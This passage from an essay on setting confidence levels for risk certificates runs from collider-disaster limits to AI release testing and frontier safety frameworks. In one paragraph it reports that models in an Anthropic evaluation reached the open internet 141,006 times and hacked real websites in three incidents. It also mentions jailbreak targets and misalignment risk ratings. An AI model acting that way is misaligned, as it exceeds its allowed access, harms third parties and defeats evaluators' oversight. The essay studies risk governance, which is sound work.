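Kent also calculated a limit that counts future people. If ten billion people at a time live for 100 years each over the Earth's remaining billion years, destroying the Earth would prevent about 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times his earlier figure for the loss, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² per year. He admitted that this step is controversial.

| Standard | Highest acceptable risk per year |
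|---|---|
| No greater than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid | 10⁻⁹ |
| No more than one expected death in ten years | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Radiation policy, counting living people | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Radiation policy, counting future people | 10⁻²² |

The bound from the stars is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. It fails all four standards and is about two million times too high for the third. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had discussed the asteroid standard as a justification. Kent rejected it because a natural danger doesn't entitle anyone to add an avoidable one. He pointed out that everybody alive will die within about 120 years anyway, but that this wouldn't excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year.

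Kent also considered the objection that RHIC might lead to discoveries that save lives, and that even a small chance of a very large benefit could offset a tiny risk. He accepted that this could justify running the experiment, but not calling the risk negligible. Others might object that such strict limits would stop too many human activities. Kent replied that nobody had shown this, and that more theoretical work and a cautious start could almost certainly have lowered the bound for RHIC.

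Four physicists had also reviewed the danger for Brookhaven. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), they argued in their first report that theory "firmly excluded" a strangelet disaster and that empirical evidence also ruled it out. Kent says that in the first version they described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error." They removed this description after he criticized it.

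In the revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues rest their case on physics and say they don't try to decide what risk would be acceptable. A dangerous strangelet would need to be stable in bulk, survive as a tiny lump, form in a gold collision and have a negative charge, and they give separate reasons to doubt each of these. They don't regard the evidence from the Moon and stars as central. They say it can be evaded with odd enough assumptions, such as a strangelet that decays before it reaches a star but lasts long enough to do harm in a laboratory. But they add that such assumptions don't make a disaster at RHIC any more likely.

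This is a good reply to anyone who reads 2 × 10⁻⁸ as an estimate. The bound is no lower because only a limited number of similar collisions have occurred in nature, and the true risk may well be zero, as Kent agreed. But Dar and colleagues can't use the same reply, because they deliberately avoided relying on theories about the collisions. Kent also thought the theoretical case might be defensible, but objected that the original public case had relied on the bounds too. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek new approval after the revision.

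The theoretical case doesn't include a figure for how small the risk has to be, so there is nothing to compare with 10⁻¹⁵. Such a figure could also have given false comfort. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, in a talk about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Any argument for that number is vastly more likely to contain an error, which is the problem Ord and colleagues identified.

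δ had very little to do with the dispute. Kent noted in 2015 that the Brookhaven physicists hadn't stated a confidence level for their bounds, which they based on the Moon's survival. They had effectively asked what risk would have produced one dangerous strangelet on the Moon in its lifetime. At that level of risk, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so the bounds correspond to a δ of 0.37.

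The Moon's survival gives a bound proportional to ln(1/δ). The most cautious bound in the revised report was 10⁻⁵, which would become 3 × 10⁻⁵ at δ = 0.05 and 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ at δ = 0.01. These changes are trivial next to the factors of millions that separated Kent from the physicists. Demanding a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ out of fear for humanity would have raised the bound to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, making RHIC look more dangerous without changing anyone's view of how much risk was acceptable.

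Kent also found a possible answer to Rudner's question about the Manhattan Project. In a 1959 interview, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, thought Compton had made the figure up. Given the world's population in 1945, a limit of three in a million would have meant accepting about 7,000 expected deaths.

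### Ignoring tiny probabilities

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability that should concern us, which is also the reasoning behind δ ≤ c/L. It discusses the objection that this principle would forbid almost anything, since anyone can claim that a disaster would be enormous. It replies that the claimed probabilities of disasters from AI, the case it is concerned with, are far from tiny. That answers the objection for AI but leaves open what to do about a risk as small as 10⁻¹⁵, which many people think it is a mistake to worry about at all.

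Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's Mugging. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) discusses a version in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But if there is any chance that the promise is true, a large enough promise makes paying worthwhile for someone who maximizes expected value and sets no upper limit on value. Similarly, a critic who can make L arbitrarily large can push c/L low enough to stop any project.

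Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. A pessimistic rule with a fixed δ similarly treats its bounds as true and gives no weight to what happens if they are false. The parallel isn't exact, since Monton's threshold applies to the probability of an outcome and δ applies to how often a procedure fails. Still, fixing δ is closer to ignoring catastrophes than to being averse to them.

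Kosonen considers a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone certain to lose, to be a difficult challenge for this view. Suppose Ann ignores probabilities below 1%. If a fair coin lands heads, she will face a 1.5% chance of losing a million dollars, and her insurance contract against that loss will cost her $100. Before the toss, her chance of losing the million without insurance is only 0.75%, so she ignores it and pays $1 to cancel the contract. If the coin lands heads, the chance rises to 1.5%, so she pays $1, on top of the usual $100, to get the contract back. She has then paid $2 more than if she had kept it. If the coin lands tails, she has lost the $1 she paid to cancel.

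Kosonen examines resolute choice as one reply, which means making a plan for the whole sequence and sticking to it. Ann could decide before the toss either to keep the contract or to do without it, whatever happens. This protects her money, but it may require her to refuse insurance after the coin lands heads, when she would very much want it.

Small probabilities also add up. A person who ignores 1,000 separate risks of 0.1% has a 63% chance of suffering at least one of the losses. Pruss (2022) calls this long-run problem the biggest objection to ignoring small probabilities. He proposes trimming extreme outcomes instead, by replacing any value beyond a low-probability cutoff with the value at the cutoff. He thinks this can answer the objection. If the person trims the outcome of the whole series, the 63% is much too large to ignore. But a trimmed loss of a billion counts no more than a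 loss at the cutoff, so trimming doesn't suit someone averse to catastrophe.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that we have to accept one of three uncomfortable positions. The first is recklessness, which lets a tiny probability of a large enough payoff outweigh anything else. The second is timidity, which lets a slight difference in probability outweigh any difference in payoff size. The third is to allow circular preferences. Cibinel (2023) argues that ignoring small probabilities leads either to circular preferences or to verdicts as extreme as those it was meant to avoid, and that varying the threshold with the context doesn't help.

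For bad outcomes, a fixed δ is timid because it stays the same even if the disaster becomes a thousand times larger. Setting δ = c/L is reckless unless the loss L has an upper limit. A company can set a limit by counting only people now alive, which keeps δ from falling much below 10⁻¹⁰. It should disclose this choice, because including future people at Kent's figure would lower δ by another factor of about ten million.

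### What can carry the aversion

If δ can't express aversion to catastrophe, the rule needs another way to express it. The main candidates are a utility function that gives large losses extra weight, a measure based on the worst outcomes, and a separate limit on the chance of disaster. The table applies several scores to the two factories, again with 5% of controllers faulty.

| Score | First factory | Second factory |
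|---|---|---|
| Value at risk (95%) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.795 | −49,999 |
| Expected shortfall (worst 5%) | 0.7 | −1,000,000 |
| At most a 1% chance of losing 1,000 or more | passes | fails |

Value at risk is the level that outcomes reach or exceed at least 95% of the time. Like a lower confidence bound, it doesn't depend on how bad the remaining 5% are. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, corrects this by averaging the worst 5% of outcomes.

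A utility function can express either sense of catastrophe aversion. Counting d deaths as a loss of d makes the rule neutral, and counting them as d^1.2 makes it averse in the stronger sense. A loss that would end a series of deployments should also include the later gains it prevents. The evaluator then computes a lower bound on average utility, and δ again describes only how often that bound may be false.

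Ayres and Sandilya (1986) point out in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion* that maximizing expected utility limits how much anyone may give up to prevent a catastrophe. If a catastrophe has probability q and would reduce utility to zero, removing the risk is worth at most a fraction q of what we have, so a one-in-a-million danger justifies giving up no more than a millionth. Someone who would give up more has to assign the catastrophe a utility far below zero, which widens the range of possible utilities and makes the bound much harder to compute from data.

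Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, measure this cost for one family of utility functions. They score an uncertain reward X as

−(1/β) ln E[e^(−βX)]

where E is the average and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Suppose an option pays 1 but has a 1% chance of losing 10, for an average of 0.89. Its score is about 0.80 at β = 0.1 and −5.4 at β = 1. In their guarantee, β is separate from δ, which is the chance that the learner fails to find a nearly optimal policy.

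The amount of data needed grows exponentially with β times the number of steps the learner looks ahead. At about 20 steps, raising β from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the main term in Bahrami and colleagues' formula by about 5,500. They also prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. With Hoeffding's bound, lowering δ takes much less extra data, partly because it doesn't require learning anything about the rare, very bad outcomes.

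Expected shortfall is easier to explain to a board or a regulator, and it needs no utility function. In Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, it appears as a special case of a more general score:

the largest value of b + E[u(X − b)], over all numbers b

For expected shortfall over the worst 5%, u(t) is 20t when t is negative and 0 otherwise. At the second factory, b = 0.8 gives 0.8 − 20 × 0.05 × 1,000,000.8 = −1,000,000, as in the table. Other choices of u give the ordinary average or Bahrami and colleagues' score. Wang and colleagues combine the score with a pessimistic penalty for thin data, so a user can choose the attitude to risk through u and the confidence level through δ. They cover two cases, one where the score is applied at each step and one where it is applied once to the total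 reward.

Averaging the worst 5% of outcomes expresses only a limited aversion to catastrophe, because it multiplies the weight on each of those outcomes by 20, however bad the outcome is. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 and a 1-in-100 chance of losing 100 both lower the score by 20, although a catastrophe-averse person would consider the first worse. If the evaluator averages only the worst 0.5%, the first lowers the score by 200 and the second by 100.

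Estimating outcomes further into the tail takes more data. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, estimate the whole distribution of rewards from old records and compute a lower bound on the user's chosen risk measure. For expected shortfall over the worst 5%, their general argument multiplies the error in the estimated distribution by 20. In the simplest case, with rewards between 0 and 1, 1,000 direct trials and δ = 0.05, the margin rises from 0.039 for the average to about 0.77. Reducing it to 0.039 again would take 400 times as many trials. For the worst 0.5%, the margin would be 7.7, which makes the bound vacuous because it exceeds the whole range of rewards.

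The margin for expected shortfall shrinks with more data at the same rate as the margin for the average, as Wan and colleagues emphasize, but it starts from a much larger value. An estimate of expected shortfall also can't reflect a disaster that isn't in the records. The worst 5% of 1,000 trials are 50 outcomes, and a one-in-five-million loss will almost certainly not be among them.

A separate constraint keeps the catastrophe out of the reward. The company sets the highest acceptable chance of disaster and picks the best option that stays within it. Some European regulators use a version that limits, for every number of deaths d, how often accidents may kill d or more people. Suppose accidents that kill at least ten people may happen once in 1,000 years. If the limit is inversely proportional to d, accidents that kill at least 1,000 may happen once in 100,000 years. If it is inversely proportional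 to the square of d, which expresses aversion in the stronger sense, they may happen once in ten million years.

Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theoretical basis. A limit also rules out an option just over it, however great the benefits, without penalizing the danger of an option just under it. A company can reduce this problem by using the limit to rule out the worst options and then counting the remaining risk against the others when it compares them.

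For ordinary accidents, a constraint is probably most practical, because the company can test it separately without widening the range of the reward. For the largest catastrophes, testing alone can't work. Showing at δ = 0.05 that the risk is below Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year would require running the collider for about 3 × 10¹⁵ years without destroying the Earth.

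## Setting and recording delta for a series of AI releases

Unlike the risk that a collider destroys the Earth, some harms from AI models are small and common enough to measure by testing. Suppose a developer plans 20 releases of an office assistant that might leak a client's confidential data or delete files without permission. Before each release, the developer tests five candidate versions for both harms and publishes an upper bound on the rate of each.

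### Dividing 0.05 among 200 bounds

The developer accepts a 5% chance that any certificate in the series is false. Dividing this equally among 20 releases gives each release a δ of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Each release needs 10 bounds, one for each harm in each candidate, so each bound gets a δ of 0.0025/10 = 0.00025.

The simplest way to earn a certificate is a clean record, which takes roughly ln(1/δ)/p\* independent trials.

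| p\* | Clean trials if every bound uses δ = 0.05 | Clean trials if every bound uses δ = 0.00025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 8,290 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 8.3 million |

Dividing the budget nearly triples the testing, but with 200 independent bounds at 0.05 each, at least one false bound could be practically certain.

The choice of p\* matters far more. The union bound allows bounds to share data, so a single trial can check for both harms. Five candidates then need about 41,000 trials per release at p\* = 10⁻³, which is about 690 hours of work if a person spends a minute checking each one. At p\* = 10⁻⁶, the checking would take one person about 360 years. But a tolerance of 10⁻³ allows up to 10,000 expected leaks in ten million uses, even if every certificate is true.

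The developer needs ten shares because clients use the published bounds to decide what to trust the assistant with. If the developer published only verdicts and approved only candidates that passed both tests, five shares would be enough, and a clean record would take about 7,600 trials.

Requiring a clean record can also reject good candidates. A candidate that leaks data once in 10,000 uses has one-tenth the leak rate allowed by p\* = 10⁻³, but only a 44% chance of completing 8,290 trials without a leak. With about 14,800 trials, the developer could allow up to three leaks at the same δ, and this candidate would pass 94% of the time. The developer has to fix the number of trials beforehand and should use the exact Clopper–Pearson bound. GS and colleagues warn that the usual normal approximation is unreliable for rates near zero. With no leaks, it gives an upper bound of zero, however short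 the test.

These figures also hold only if the trials are independent. GS and colleagues restart their simulator from a fresh random state for every episode so that nothing carries over. Trials would not be independent if the assistant remembered earlier ones or if the test prompts were written from a few templates. With families of 25 prompts and the correlation of 0.1 that Kaur uses as an example, the developer would need about 28,000 prompts to match 8,290 independent ones.

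### When the assumptions matter more than delta

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument behind a release's certificate has a serious flaw. If such a flaw makes the certificate false half the time, as in the earlier example, it adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk that the certificate is false, twice as much as the release's δ of 0.0025 does. The table shows what the developer gains from reducing each source of risk.

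| Change | Limit on the chance of a false certificate, per release | Clean trials per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75% | 8,300 |
| δ ten times smaller | 0.52% | 10,600 |
| Assumption risk halved | 0.50% | 8,300 |
| Assumption risk ten times smaller | 0.30% | 8,300 |

Halving the assumption risk helps slightly more than making δ ten times smaller, and it takes no extra trials of the candidates. The developer states a 5% chance of at least one false certificate over the whole series, but the chance could be as much as 15% if each release has its own separate risk of a flaw. If any flaw would be shared by all 20 releases, the chance is about 5.5%, but that flaw could make all 20 certificates false.

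So the developer should keep δ unchanged and look for independent evidence. It could pay another company to write new test prompts and judge the outputs, or run a supervised pilot with a few clients and compare the leak rate with the rate in testing. It could also change the assumptions, for example by certifying the assistant only for the kinds of office work it tested and withdrawing the certificate if clients start using the assistant for anything else.

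Choosing a smaller δ does not help if an evaluator wrongly assumes that the test environment is sealed. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and that they hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only in a large review of past records, which it began after events at another developer, OpenAI.

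### A record to publish with each certificate

Anyone relying on a certificate needs to know what would make it false and who decided how much risk of that to accept. The developer can put this on one page, as in the following example for the seventh release.

| Entry | Seventh release |
|---|---|
| Failure event | At least one of the ten published upper bounds is below the true harm rate |
| δ | 0.0025 for the release, 0.00025 for each bound |
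| p\* | One leak per 1,000 uses, and one unauthorized deletion per 1,000 uses |
| Total budget | 0.05 for 20 releases, in equal shares; 0.0175 used so far, including this release |
| Loss if a bound is false | About $40 million, for a recall and compensation |
| Assumptions | Trials are independent; test prompts resemble clients' prompts; reviewers notice every leak and deletion. Estimated chance of a serious flaw: 1% |
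| Who chose δ | The board's safety committee, after consulting clients |
| When | March 3, five weeks before testing began |

Readers can use the loss entry to check whether the budget is reasonable. If the assumptions hold, the expected loss from false certificates over the series is at most 0.05 × $40 million = $2 million. A client who thinks a false certificate would do ten times as much damage can redo the calculation with their own figure.

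The failure event needs the most careful wording in the record. "The assistant is unsafe" is too vague to check, and "a client suffers a leak" is wrong because a certificate with p\* = 10⁻³ can be true even if many leaks occur. The record should also count candidates that failed.

A reader can spot several signs of a bad choice from such a record, or from the gaps in it:

- Someone chose δ after seeing results. One leak in 8,290 trials gives an upper bound of 1.3 per 1,000 at δ = 0.00025, so the candidate fails. It would pass at 0.0025, and a manager could claim that the release's whole share was always meant for this bound. The date in the record prevents that.
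- The budget starts again at each release. If every release gets a new 0.05, the promised 5% no longer covers the series.
- δ is far below the assumption risk. A δ of 10⁻⁹ next to a 1% chance of a serious flaw makes the certificate look much stronger than it is.
- There is no p\*. "We are 99.9% confident that the assistant is safe" could describe one that leaks data once in a hundred uses or once in a billion.

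### What AI developers publish

The largest AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most capable models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined 12 of the resulting frameworks and found that none combined the severity of a harm with the probability at which it would become unacceptable, and that no company documented a process for setting its tolerance.

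Some companies do quantify the harm. xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These figures belong in the "loss" entry of the record, but without a probability they don't specify how much risk the company will accept.

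The review also found no measurable targets for safeguards, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. A company could show at δ = 0.00025 that it meets this target if 826 independent jailbreak attempts all failed, although the result would cover only attacks like those in the test.

Later versions take much the same approach. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each of four capability thresholds, but it attaches no probability or confidence level to these arguments. Some of the thresholds are numerical, but these measure capability, such as whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has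 passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, focuses mainly on capability levels at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm." An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but criticizes it for relying on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders. OpenAI still relies on its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) described as its foundation when it published a second framework in May 2026 to address new laws.

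In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached its critical threshold, but it gave no confidence level. The standard is cautious because it puts the burden of proof on safety, much as a pessimistic rule does. But no finite test can rule out a capability with certainty, so a company that says it has ruled one out must have accepted some chance of being wrong. Without a confidence level, outsiders can't tell whether that chance was 5% or one in a million.

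### Verbal ratings of risk

When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it described its new Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk" across its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the ratings in the August edition of the *Risk Report* (2026) are verbal. It rates a severe, widespread and undetected form of misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies in the model's own behaviour, as "very unlikely," and catastrophic harm from such misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated."

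As thezvi explains, the argument treats each type of risk as the product of three quantities: the probability that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. These quantities are difficult to multiply when they are stated in words. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and expect safeguards to miss 40% of the harm, which gives 0.4% of the full harm. Another might use 10% and 50%, which gives 5%, more than ten times as much. Anthropic could reduce this ambiguity by defining each word as a range of probabilities, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

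Anthropic's arguments supported a rating of "very low," but it allowed for assumption risk by choosing "low" because of increased uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Moving to a worse rating was a better response than claiming higher confidence in the same argument. The ratings have no numerical scale, so nobody can say how large the allowance was.

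Outside reviewers can check the assumptions, providing the kind of independent evidence the office developer needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from AI that automates research, and found problems with the rigour of the argument and the interpretation of the evidence.

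An outside review is less independent if the developer controls what reviewers see or publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that their review of the August report relied only on that report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They state that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback didn't change their conclusions.

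### Whether frameworks should include numbers

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that in British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits play the role of p\*, so a regulator still has to decide how confident it must be that a plant meets them. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that capabilities show what harm is possible but often leave out external factors, such as the number of attackers. This makes it harder to tell how strong the safeguards need to be.

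There is a reasonable case for leaving probabilities out. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very wide range instead of a clear threshold. They recommend setting "good, not perfect" thresholds, with a margin of safety, in time to prevent harm. They don't reject numbers altogether, since they also recommend relating the likelihood of each outcome to its severity.

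For a claim like "this model won't help cause a global catastrophe," a δ would probably mislead people. There is no set of independent trials to calculate it from, and nearly all the risk lies in the assumptions. But developers can measure many parts of the argument, such as how often monitoring catches a planted attack and how often a model refuses a dangerous request. They could publish p\* and δ for those parts and give a range of probabilities for the rest.

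An explicit tolerance also makes it easier to notice when a company weakens its standards, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues. Anthropic publishes each version of its policy and marks most of the changes, so readers can see that it reworded its threshold for novel biological weapons in May 2026, but they still have to judge whether the new wording permits more risk. If both versions had stated a probability, readers could compare them much more easily.

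### Who should choose

The developer knows its models best and can act quickly. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra within days of the test results. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety measures could keep up. A regulator probably wouldn't have moved as fast. But a developer earns money from a release while other people bear much of the harm, so it will tend to choose too large a δ.

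Competition makes this worse. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It later separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. A company may have good reasons for changing its policy, but outsiders can't count on a limit the company is free to revise. thezvi expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

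A regulator can hold every developer to the same standard, so none loses business by being careful, and it can add up the risks across companies. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the risks depend on the choices of the societies that govern AI as well as the people who build it, and proposes principles for legislation.

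California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which may encourage developers to write vague frameworks unless the law also requires numbers. A promise to use a δ of 0.0025 is much easier to enforce than a promise to provide a strong argument. If a regulator sets the numbers instead, it needs information that the developer holds, and its rules may be out of date within a year.

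The case for involving the public in choosing δ is that they bear the harm and that, as Rudner argued, the choice depends on values. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds through discussion among many kinds of stakeholders, and Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for panels to do this. Few people have an opinion on whether δ should be 0.0025 or 0.001, but they are more likely to have one on how many leaks are too many, or how much risk a company may take with their data.

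Splitting the decision is probably best. The public, through elected representatives or a panel, would set p\* and the largest acceptable expected loss. A regulator would turn these into a total budget and track how much each developer has used. The developer would divide its share among tests, and an evaluator it can't overrule would estimate the assumption risk and the loss from a false certificate.

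For the office assistant, an acceptable expected loss of $2 million and a loss of $40 million per false certificate give a total δ of 2/40 = 0.05. If the evaluator put the loss per false certificate at $400 million, the total δ would fall to 0.005 and each bound would get 0.000025. A clean record would then take about 10,600 trials instead of 8,300, an increase of 28%. A tenfold disagreement about p\* would change the number of trials by a factor of ten, so a panel with only a day should spend most of it on p\*.
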